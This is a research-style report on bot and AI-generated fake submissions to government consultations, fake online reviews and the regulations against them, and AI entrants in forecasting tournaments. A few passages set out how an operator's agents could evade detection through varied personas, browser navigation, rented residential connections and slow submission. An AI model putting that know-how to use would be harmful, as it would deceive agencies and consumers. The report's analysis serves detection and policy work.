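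In *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, former air board chair Nichols argues that legislators should tighten the law on using someone's name in this way if it is too unclear for a prosecution. She points to Senate Bill 1159, which State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February. As introduced, the bill would make clear that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under California's laws on open meetings and public records, and would let agencies ignore comments generated by AI. This would help against an autonomous agent that files comments on its own behalf or under an invented name. It would less obviously address residents' complaint that their own names were used, which would be just as objectionable if a person had typed the emails.

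Filters for AI text have the same weakness. Bloomberg reported in June that some agencies were considering systems to screen out AI-generated comments, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a filter could reject a comment from a real resident who asked a chatbot for help with spelling, yet accept a form letter sent under a stolen name, as it would have accepted the 8.5 million comments from the broadband campaign.

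The district is considering a secure portal for comments and a requirement that every submission come from a verified human. Plummer wants the emails investigated but worries that these measures will discourage real people from commenting. Any identity check has to be useful enough to outweigh that effect. A portal would also make no difference to messages sent directly to board members, as Klink's were, unless the members agreed to disregard them.

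## The British consultation on disposable vapes

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care rejected 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to its 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as the work of bots. The department ran its own online form and could see how each response reached it. The ban that the bots opposed went ahead. In 2026 several news outlets described the bots as AI bots, but there is no evidence that they used AI.

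### 90,835 nearly empty forms

The consultation ran from 12 October to 6 December 2023 and covered tobacco sales, vape flavours, packaging and disposable vapes. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) gave the number of bots and analysed only the other 27,921 responses. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath wrote about the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, more than two years after it became public.

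Maani and Gilmore used a freedom of information request to find out what the rejected responses contained. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a detailed account of their paper, none of the responses included written text. All but two answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those 90,833 opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The same number claimed to have heard about the consultation through social media.

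Among the genuine respondents who answered the question about disposables, 79.6% supported restrictions, 18% opposed them and 2.4% didn't know. Maani and Gilmore calculate that 81.3% would have appeared to oppose restrictions if the department had counted the bots. The published percentages give 80.7% if all 27,921 genuine respondents answered, since about 5,000 opponents and some 90,800 bots make 95,800 out of 118,756. The contamination formula gives the same result. Fakes made up 76.5% of the pool and were 82 points more opposed than everyone else, which raises opposition by 63 points. The question was optional, and the figure rises to 81.3% if about 26,800 genuine respondents answered it. Counting the "don't knows" as opponents would also produce 81.3%. On any of these assumptions, counting the bots would have turned majority support for restrictions into apparent majority opposition.

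Whoever sent the bots used many more than they needed. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about 17,200, so about that number of fake opponents would have produced a tie. Far fewer bots would have been enough on some other questions. On restricting vape flavours, 47% were in favour and 51% against, and about 1,100 fake supporters would have closed the gap.

### How the department caught them

The department looked for data that were "incompatible with the survey flow followed by genuine respondents". People filling in an online form by hand see the questions in a set order and can't skip the compulsory ones, which here included a declaration of any links to the tobacco industry. A program can bypass the pages and send answers straight to the server, sometimes in combinations the form would not allow. The department did not publish an example, so the actual mismatch may have been different.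 It also found many duplicate responses sent in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

These checks don't depend on respondents' opinions, so a vaper who opposed the ban and filled in the form normally would have passed them. The department could also run them without writing to anyone and waiting for an answer.

However, nobody outside the government has been able to repeat the checks. The department refused Maani and Gilmore's request for all the responses because of the cost. It refused a narrower request because it considered the metadata and demographic details exempt under sections 24 and 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which concern national security and law enforcement. It eventually released a summary table and a file of the answers, but not the technical records that would show where the answers came from.

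Real vapers could have left similar traces by responding through a campaign website. If the site let them object with one click and forwarded their answers from its own server, the department would have received thousands of identical, nearly empty responses from a few addresses. Vape sellers were certainly mobilising their customers. Paine (2023), in *The Vaping 2023 Consultation*, told customers of the retailer Vape Club that it was "vital that as many vapers as possible" complete the questionnaire. But an organiser whose 90,000 supporters had been publicly dismissed as bots would have had good reason to complain, and none of the published accounts mentions such a complaint. The department's classification is probably right, although its server records would be much better evidence than the lack of a reported complaint.

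Maani and Gilmore say they cannot identify a source, a motive or a commercial sponsor. They think the volume and uniformity of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, consistent with the tobacco industry's past behaviour. They cite an earlier consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. About 238,000 of those campaign responses supported plain packaging, however, which weakens the precedent. In the vaping consultation, 64% of respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry favoured restricting disposables. Makers of disposable vapes, shops that sold them, or a single annoyed customer with some programming skill could also have had a motive.

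### Why this was probably not AI

Bowthorpe (2026) wrote in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* that artificial intelligence bots had created more than three-quarters of the responses. Sarwar (2026) also referred to AI bots in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, and the Guardian described the episode as a suspected first attempt to use AI to derail British health policy. Maani and Gilmore name no technology. *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the press release from Gilmore's university, the University of Bath, mentions only bots and automation.

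An ordinary script could have ticked the same three boxes 90,000 times without a language model, and the duplicates and skipped pages are what one would expect from a crude script. The script's author might have used a chatbot to help write it, but the responses would look the same either way.

An autonomous agent like Westwood's would have avoided most of the signs that gave these bots away. It would open the form in a browser and go through the pages in order. Its personas would give varied answers and write something in a few of the 27 text boxes. In Weiss's 2019 study, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, readers already could not tell machine-written text from people's. A nearly empty form is also an unreliable sign of a bot. In *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, suspected bots left 5% of questions blank on average,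 compared with 13% for probable humans.

IP addresses would still be a clue if the operator ran all the agents from a few connections. *Perceptions and Interest in Healthy Longevity Medicine Among Adults in Nigeria*, a survey whose researchers had to screen out suspected bots without such records, describes IP addresses and response times as the strongest indicators of automation. A careful operator could rent connections in many homes and submit the responses slowly. 17,200 responses spread evenly over eight weeks is about one every five minutes. At Westwood's price of five cents a survey, they would cost about $860, though the rented connections and any long written answers would add to that.

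The department could still have used typing and mouse tests like those of Zhang and colleagues if it had built them into the form beforehand. It could also have compared the total with an opinion poll. A tie on disposables would have put opposition about 30 points higher than it was among genuine respondents. But a large gap between a consultation and a poll can also mean one side has organised its supporters well, so it justifies an investigation but not deleting anybody's response.

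Language models did play a large part in a more recent tobacco consultation, run by the European Commission. The French National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) summarises an investigation by two Dutch broadcasters. Their journalists analysed over 65,000 of the 88,000 responses, classified 22,500 as AI-generated, and traced nearly all of those to a Philip Morris International tool that named the company only in small print. Smokers and vapers answered a few questions, and the tool wrote a first-person letter for them to submit. Users could choose from eleven "important aspects", ten of which were arguments against stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments the user had not chosen.

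The committee campaigns against the tobacco industry, but even by its account most of these letters came from real people. They are AI-assisted responses, and the checks that worked in Britain would have accepted them. Thousands of people signed the letters the Commission received, but nearly all the arguments came from one company's list.

### Votes or reasons

Lawyers can answer both cases by saying that a consultation collects reasons, not votes. English courts follow four rules from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. A public body must consult while its plans can still change, explain them well enough for people to respond, allow enough time, and conscientiously consider the responses. It does not have to do what most respondents want. American law is similar. In 1987, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a federal appeals court rejected the idea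 that the majority of commenters should prevail because of their numbers.

In its consultation form, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), the UK government invited people to explain every multiple-choice answer and promised to consider the responses, the evidence in them and international research. If responses were weighed only by the reasons they gave, the 90,835 bot responses would have had no influence even if the department had missed them all, because they contained no text.

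But the government also used the totals as a measure of public opinion. In a press release issued while the consultation was open, it took the response as a sign that people "care strongly about this issue". Drink and Drugs News' *Majority of public behind 'smokefree generation' plans, says government* reported on about 25,000 responses under a headline about the whole public. When ministers announced the ban, they claimed "overwhelming support" in a press release, according to Filter's *British Government to Ban Disposable Vapes, Restrict Flavors*, and said that nearly 70% of parents, teachers, health professionals and the general public were in favour. The figure was 69% of the people who chose to respond and answered that question, and they were not a cross-section of the country. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of the individuals who responded but 8.7% of the population, and the South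 West of England was heavily over-represented. In 2026 a UK government document on packaging still cited the responses under the heading "Public support for change".

Ministers paid less attention to the totals when the majority disagreed with them. Although 51% opposed restrictions on flavours, the government wrote in its response that the feedback "shows support" for regulating them, and ministers sought the power to do so. They were entitled to decide that the minority had better arguments. But if the government cites a majority only when it agrees with it, campaigners will reasonably conclude that large numbers of responses are worth having.

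In 2011 the law professor Nina Mendelson made a serious argument for giving some weight to the number of responses. She argued that many regulations depend on value judgements as well as technical facts, and that officials should not simply ignore thousands of people who express a view about values. Cynthia Farina and colleagues replied in 2012 that a process that must justify its decisions with reasons should give little weight to preferences people have not thought through. Mendelson is right that many objections can alert officials to something they have missed. But as with the emails in Southern California, the number of objections doesn't show how many people share them, because it depends too much on who organised a campaign.

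Even when officials read the reasons people give, some counting remains. The British department used software to group individuals' written answers into themes, and it judged the strength of a theme among organisations by how often it came up. DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (May 2025) announced a trial of software called Consult, which sorts responses and ranks their themes. The government hopes Consult will help save 75,000 days of manual work a year. If a theme's rank depends on how many responses mention it, an operator with a language model can promote an argument by submitting it in a thousand different wordings. Officials would be safer with a list of distinct arguments that didn't show how many people made each one.

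### The American recommendations of 2021

The most detailed official advice on handling such comments comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. In June 2021, after the scandal over the net neutrality comments, it adopted *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. Mass comments arrive in large volumes, often as identical letters from a campaign. Computer-generated comments are those whose substance was written by software, and falsely attributed comments carry the name of somebody who did not send them. A single comment can be all three, but each category calls for a different response.

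For mass comments, the Conference recommends software that finds duplicates, and suggests that agencies could publish a single example of identical letters or invite organisers to send one letter with many signatures. It advises agencies to label computer-generated comments or store them separately, to consider tests such as reCAPTCHA, and to disclose when they have removed such comments or relied on them. It also says that people who find their names on comments they did not send should be able to have those comments removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline. This would have given the three residents in Southern California a remedy without anyone having to establish whether AI was involved.

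The British department did much of this on its own initiative, separating the bots from the other responses and publishing their number. But the recommendations predate ChatGPT, and finding duplicates does little against an operator who can have every comment worded differently. Entry tests also become less effective as attackers adapt. *Equitable spam detection and prevention in a community-engaged public health survey* describes fake respondents who learned to get past both reCAPTCHA and a screening question.

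The Conference expressly left open how much weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on each side. This omission matters because flooding a consultation is worthwhile mainly if somebody counts the responses.

### Choosing people at random

A government that wants to know how many people support a policy can survey a random sample. As with Pew's panel, nobody can sign themselves up for it. If the people who answer resemble those who don't, 1,000 randomly chosen people would be a better guide to public opinion than 27,921 volunteers.

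If the government also wants people to study the evidence and hear from both sides before they decide, it can convene a citizens' assembly. Committees of the House of Commons commissioned one on climate change in 2020. The organisers wrote to 30,000 households, received about 1,750 replies, and chose 110 members from them to match the population in age, education, region and other characteristics. The country has about 28 million households, so someone would have needed to control roughly 15,000 addresses to expect to plant one fake member.

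The assembly met over six weekends and cost about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 per member. No department could afford this for every consultation. About 94% of the invited households did not reply, and although the organisers could correct for age or education, they could not fully correct for willingness to give up six weekends. A vote among 110 people has a margin of error of about 9 points. Whoever picks the expert speakers also has considerable influence over the result, so lobbyists may shift their efforts from the public form to the choice of speakers.

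An assembly can't replace an open call for evidence either. The vaping consultation heard from 896 organisations, and 148 respondents attached documents. Some of these documents may have contained information that no random group of citizens would have. It makes sense to keep the open form for evidence, stop publishing percentages from it, pay for a random survey when public support matters to the decision, and hold assemblies only for the few large questions that justify their cost.

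Random selection also has to be genuine. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly lost seven members after it emerged that a recruiter for the polling company Red C had signed them up by telephone through friends and family instead of knocking on doors.

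## Fake online reviews written by language models

A review site depends largely on whoever decides to post, whereas a government can choose its respondents at random. Readers of a star rating assume that the reviewers used the product and that nobody paid for their opinion. Sellers were buying fake reviews long before language models. Being able to generate the text for free makes little difference on sites that check purchases, but more on sites where anyone can post.

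### What a fake review costs

*Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project (Osborne, 2026), describes a black market in reviews that operates openly. Sellers use Facebook to find people who will post five-star reviews in return for free products or a commission. Specialised websites do the same on a larger scale, coordinating individuals or bots. On Amazon, the reviewer usually orders the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back privately, often through PayPal. Because the order was real, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase. Small businesses can also swap reviews, each praising the other without having been a customer.

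Suppose a gadget sells for $25, costs $8 to make and deliver, and carries a 15% marketplace commission. A seller who refunds the buyer in exchange for a review loses the $8 and the $3.75 commission, and might pay a broker another $5, for a total of $16.75. Using a language model to write the review would save almost none of this, because the buyer already writes it as part of the deal.

Fake reviews now cost almost nothing to write. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, found that the average review on Trustpilot, a large site for rating businesses, is 33 words long. At the July 2024 price of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a thousand reviews of that length cost about three cents, not counting the instructions. On a site that doesn't require a purchase, writing used to be a larger part of the expense, and the main cost now is the accounts. New accounts attract suspicion.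 An AI agent could keep an account busy with plausible activity, but anyone who wants a two-year-old account still has to wait two years or buy one.

A fake review does not always come from a fake participant, because paid reviewers are real people. An honest complaint is still genuine if the customer used a chatbot to tidy the wording.

### How many reviews are fake or AI-written

Published estimates often don't distinguish fake reviews from AI-written ones. The British government estimated in 2023 that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, whether written by a person or a machine. Trustpilot reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, but this counts only the ones it caught.

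Most estimates of how many reviews are AI-written come from companies that sell detection services. In December 2024 the Transparency Company, which looks for review fraud, reported on 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It judged 14% likely to be fake and was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million, or about 3%. In 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector, ran it on about 30,000 Amazon reviews of 500 best-selling products and classified about 3% as AI-generated. If the detector wrongly flagged even 1% of human reviews, about a third of the reviews it flagged would be human-written. Pangram also found that 93% of the reviews it classified as AI-generated were verified purchases. It isn't possible to tell from the text whether these came from honest customers using a chatbot or from buyers promised a refund for their review.

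Lerman and colleagues studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 without using a text detector. They compared the week before with the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a model. Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link it to a confirmed transaction or experience, so unverified reviews should be easier to fake. The researchers subtracted the change in verified reviews after each date from the change in unverified reviews. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both kinds equally, such as a holiday.

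After the OpenAI announcements, the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. The average rating fell by 0.017 stars. New models accounted for most of the effect, and price cuts for little of it. About 560,000 unverified reviews appeared in the ten weeks after the ten announcement dates. If the effect was the same at companies with many reviews and companies with few, it added about 1,900 one-star reviews.

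Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that firms use AI to attack their competitors. This is plausible, because at Trustpilot's mean rating of 4.18, a one-star review moves the average nearly four times as far as a five-star one. They also consider their estimate a lower bound, since it leaves out reviews Trustpilot had removed and any AI reviews that were already appearing before each date.

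But unhappy customers who use a new chatbot to write their complaints would produce the same pattern. Other results fit the sabotage theory poorly. The number of reviews did not clearly rise, and the texts did not become more alike, although the researchers had expected AI writing to have that effect. The effect on ratings was strongest three to five days after each date and then faded, although the new model was still available. Lerman and colleagues suggest that the forgers may have posted their reviews in a burst or that Trustpilot's filters may have adapted. The study is good evidence that unverified reviews became slightly more negative after these dates, but weaker evidence that fake reviews were the reason. It does not estimate what share of the reviews AI wrote.

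### Whether people or models can tell

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues showed 50 reviews of home and kitchen products to 288 British adults. Half were real Amazon reviews, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half. The researchers had studied 1,000 real reviews and told the model to imitate the features they found, including about five mistakes for every ten reviews.

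The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the AI ones. Participants who were more confident or more familiar with language models were no more accurate. People tended to distrust praise, so they were better at spotting fake reviews with high ratings and more easily fooled by fake complaints. If this holds outside the experiment, a firm that posts fake complaints about a rival is more likely to fool readers than one that posts fake praise for itself.

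Seven language models did no better on the same reviews, with accuracy between 35.6% and 50%. On average, they detected about 9% of the AI-written reviews. Grok-3 classified every review as real, and o1 correctly identified its own writing once in 75 attempts.

These models date from early 2025 and had not been trained for the task, and all 25 AI reviews came from one set of instructions. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model trained to detect fakes did well at a task people found difficult, but also research suggesting that such detectors can fail on text from an unfamiliar model. A review of about 30 words gives any detector little text to analyze. The experiment tested only whether a machine had written the words. Nobody checked that the 25 human reviewers were honest, and at the British government's rate two or three of them would have been dishonest.

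### What a good detector would do

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fake reviews and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. If 5% of reviews are fake, a batch of 1,000 contains 50 fake reviews and 950 genuine ones. On average, the detector flags 47.5 of the fake reviews and 19 of the genuine ones, so about 29% of the reviews it flags are genuine. That share depends heavily on how common fake reviews are.

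| Judge | Fakes per 1,000 | Fakes flagged | Genuine reviews flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 50 | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| Same detector | 10 | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |
| People as accurate as those in Meng and colleagues' study | 50 | 18 | 325 | 95% |

Trustpilot received about 18,900 reviews a day in Lerman and colleagues' sample. If 5% of those were fake, this detector would wrongly flag about 360 genuine reviews a day. A site might use such a detector to decide which reviews to examine more closely, but it would need other evidence before deleting them.

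Detectors of AI text have the same weakness as the filters proposed for public comments, because they detect whether AI wrote a review, not whether the review is fake. Suppose a batch of 1,000 reviews contains 50 fakes, all written by AI, and a tenth of the genuine customers also used a chatbot. A detector that never made a mistake about AI authorship would flag the 50 fakes and 95 genuine reviews. If a batch included fakes written by people, the detector would miss them.

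### Accounts, timing and purchases

Trustpilot says its automated systems find about 82% of the fake reviews it removes. According to Lerman and colleagues, these systems analyse hundreds of data points to find unusual or coordinated behaviour. This behaviour is harder to disguise than wording because a review broker has a limited number of accounts and must use them for many clients.

If a broker with 500 accounts gives each client reviews from 50 of them, any two clients will share an average of five reviewers (50 × 50/500). Two unrelated products, each with 50 reviewers drawn at random from a million customers, would share an average of 0.0025. People who buy a tent may well buy a sleeping bag too, but unrelated products that keep sharing reviewers are suspicious. Rewriting the reviews doesn't change the overlap, and the broker would need a million accounts to reduce it to 0.0025.

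In a 2022 paper, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues tested whether the network of products and reviewers on Amazon could reveal fake reviews. They had watched sellers recruit reviewers on Facebook, so they knew which products had bought reviews. Those products formed tight clusters in the network, and a program that looked only for such clusters could identify them accurately without any known examples of fraud. The data predate ChatGPT, but the method doesn't use the reviews' wording, so AI-written text should not weaken it much. A broker who recruits new people for every job would be harder to catch, though finding them costs more. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person would stop brokers from inventing accounts, but not from paying real people for reviews.

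Timing alone is a weaker clue. Lerman and colleagues consider it mostly unlikely that a company would normally get more than 20 unverified reviews in a day, and they saw weak signs that such days became more common after OpenAI's announcements. Yet about a fifth of the unverified reviews in their sample arrived on days when a company got at least 20 of them. Some of these bursts may have been fraud, but a company can also get a burst of reviews after emailing all its customers at once or appearing in the news. Bursts are stronger evidence of fraud when the accounts involved have also reviewed the same unrelated businesses.

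Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy purchase verification. This would stop someone from posting a thousand AI-written reviews of a shop they have never used, but a fake reviewer could still buy something and have the money refunded. It also keeps out some honest reviewers, such as a restaurant guest whose meal someone else paid for. Verification costs almost nothing for a site that sells the products itself, but a site such as Trustpilot has to rely partly on records from the businesses being reviewed, which have an interest in which customers they invite to write reviews.

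### Effects on ratings and sales

The best evidence on sales is also from before ChatGPT. In another 2022 paper, He, Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio found that Amazon products had higher ratings and more reviews for a short time after their sellers bought fake reviews. The researchers used a brief change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of the reviews from that of other marketing, and found that the reviews had a large effect on sales. When sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, especially for new products. This suggests that many of these sellers had poor products and had misled their customers.

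No comparable study has measured what AI-written fakes do to sales. The average change that Lerman and colleagues found is too small to matter much to a typical company. In a study of Seattle restaurants, Michael Luca estimated that an extra star on Yelp raised revenue by 5–9%. By that estimate, even if a company's overall rating fell by 0.017 stars, it would lose at most about 0.15% of its revenue. But an average over 72,000 companies could hide serious damage to a few.

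Unrepresentative reviews can drastically change a company's rating. In a case against the review site Sitejabber, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, objected to ratings that the site had collected through surveys before customers received what they had bought. Without those ratings, one business would have had an average of 2.19 stars, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. No AI was involved. The ratings came from real customers, who could not yet have known whether the product was any good.

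Sellers can also use fake reviews to outweigh genuine complaints. The FTC alleges that Premium Home Service, a Chicago company, created thousands of listings for local repair firms that did not exist and posted invented five-star reviews to dilute real one-star reviews. If a listing has ten one-star reviews, 70 fake five-star reviews raise its average to 4.5. A chatbot's ability to generate free text helps here, because it can write reviews from 70 invented customers in minutes, while an owner would tire of writing them by hand.

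### The American rule

The FTC's rule on fake reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or what experience they had, and from paying for a particular opinion. The rule covers AI-generated reviews, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). A customer who uses a chatbot to help write an honest review does not break the rule.

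The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each of the 70 reviews in the example above as a violation, the maximum would be about $3.7 million, far more than the reviews cost to produce. How well this deters anyone depends on the chance of being caught, and the FTC announced no enforcement in the first year. On 22 December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The law firm KJK (2026) says the conduct included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

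The first cases followed in 2026. In April the FTC accused the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller, of using reviews by employees and vendors and offering customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The FTC also alleged that bots ran fake social media profiles for the company. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but the FTC will suspend the rest once the company and its two principals have paid $750,000, because they can't afford the full amount. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) dates the real start of enforcement to this case and the suit against Premium Home Service in May.

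The fashion retailer Shein agreed to the largest payment, $100 million, on 24 November 2026. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the allegations concerned delivery times and the origin of cotton as well as reviews, so how much of the sum was for reviews is unknown. Shein did not admit liability. The order forbids it to suppress negative reviews, a practice that distorts a rating even when none of the reviews are fake.

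The FTC says most of the reviews in the TruHeight and Premium Home Service cases came from employees, relatives and rewarded customers. Investigators can prove this kind of fraud from payments and messages without analysing the text, and the same kind of evidence would also prove fraud by a business that had used a chatbot to write its reviews.

### The Rytr order

The FTC had also tried to restrict a tool for generating testimonials and reviews, which Rytr sold as part of its AI writing assistant. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC alleged in September 2024 that the tool often added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. A user who asked for a few words about a face cream might, for example, get a paragraph about cleared-up acne. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC argued that the tool's "likely only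 use" was to help people deceive. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service that generates reviews.

Two Republican commissioners dissented from the Rytr order, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside that December, finding that the complaint's facts did not support a violation and that the ban burdened a young industry. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency said it was wrong to condemn a service merely because someone could misuse it. The article appeared on the day the ten warning letters went out.

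The FTC's explanation understates the original case, which concerned how subscribers were actually using the tool. A user who generates 10,000 reviews in a month averages more than 300 a day, and it is hard to imagine an honest customer doing that. But users may not have posted every review they generated, and some may have used the feature to turn their own notes into sentences. A narrower order could have limited the number of reviews per user or stopped the tool from inventing details.

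The ban and its reversal probably both had little effect on the number of fake reviews. Any general chatbot can write a review, so a forger who lost access to Rytr could have used one instead. Posting a fake review is still illegal under the 2024 rule, whichever tool wrote it.

### The British rules

In Britain, obtaining or posting fake reviews has been automatically illegal since April 2025, when the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act added it to a list of banned practices. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide for itself that a business has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It also expects businesses that host reviews to have effective systems for preventing misleading ones. The American rule does not make a site liable merely for hosting someone else's fake review.

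The British approach puts more responsibility on the companies that can see the accounts, purchases and timing, but it has yet to produce a decision against anyone. TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* reports that the CMA sent 54 advisory letters in July 2025 and opened its first formal cases under the new law on 27 March 2026, against Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists. The law firm BCLP says the CMA is examining whether Dignity asked its staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria, and whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. Cochrane (2026), the CMA's head of consumer protection, wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* on 14 October that all five investigations were continuing, and the fines she lists are for misleading prices.

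Amazon and Google had already made commitments to the CMA on fake reviews in 2025, under the older law. Google's included putting warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught using them. Osborne recommends similar penalties for Canada and wants social media companies to act against the groups where sellers recruit reviewers. She also questions whether platforms have enough reason to enforce their own policies, since a product with inflated ratings may still earn them a commission. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.

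## AI participants in forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organiser scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Star ratings have no such check, so they can stay wrong for years. Entering an AI system as a person misleads the organiser about who took part, but it may still improve the crowd's estimate if the system's forecasts are good. It does more harm if many accounts share the same mistakes, or if one person uses many accounts to win the prize.

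### Scoring and combining forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

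Squaring the error gives forecasters an incentive to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = q. Metaculus, a large forecasting website, uses the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. This also rewards honesty but penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

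The organiser then combines the forecasts. If three people say 60%, 70% and 90%, the median is 70% and the mean about 73%. If the person who said 90% has a better record and counts three times as much, the weighted mean is 80%. Metaculus publishes a median in which recent forecasts count for more.

The Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015, pushed its combined forecasts further from 50%. If many people reach 70% from different pieces of evidence, all the evidence together probably justifies a higher figure. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. But if everyone got 70% from the same chatbot, there is no extra evidence. If the true chance is 70%, squaring the odds worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23.

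### AI against human forecasters

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) pooled forecasts from twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions. The pooled forecasts were about as accurate as those of a crowd of roughly 900 people. With so few questions, however, the study could have detected only a large difference.

Metaculus has since run regular tournaments for bots, with $175,000 in prizes a year according to its *FutureEval* (2026). A typical question asks how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records, answer some of the same questions. Metaculus compares their median forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on the other questions. For numerical questions, it uses the average instead of the median. The newest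 results are in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), published on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −0.26 means 0.3% less. The p-value for the summer difference was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as six points in either direction. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, compared with nine in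 the spring.

Bots and people compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 cup. In the interim standings for the summer cup on 20 August, a bot called laertes led with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Both results come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with Preseen.

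ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50. One who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't would score 68.9.

 

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, superforecasters were scoring 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, members of the public 62.8 and ordinary language models just over 61. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

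Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself accepts that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable over time. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows entrants the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse on those questions than a program that copied the price would have, and that none had demonstrably done better.

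The best AI systems and the best people are about level on ordinary questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general chatbots about six months behind specialised systems and reports that experts still consider AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. In an open tournament, a specialised AI system would probably be more accurate than the average person it replaced.

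### How alike the models' forecasts are

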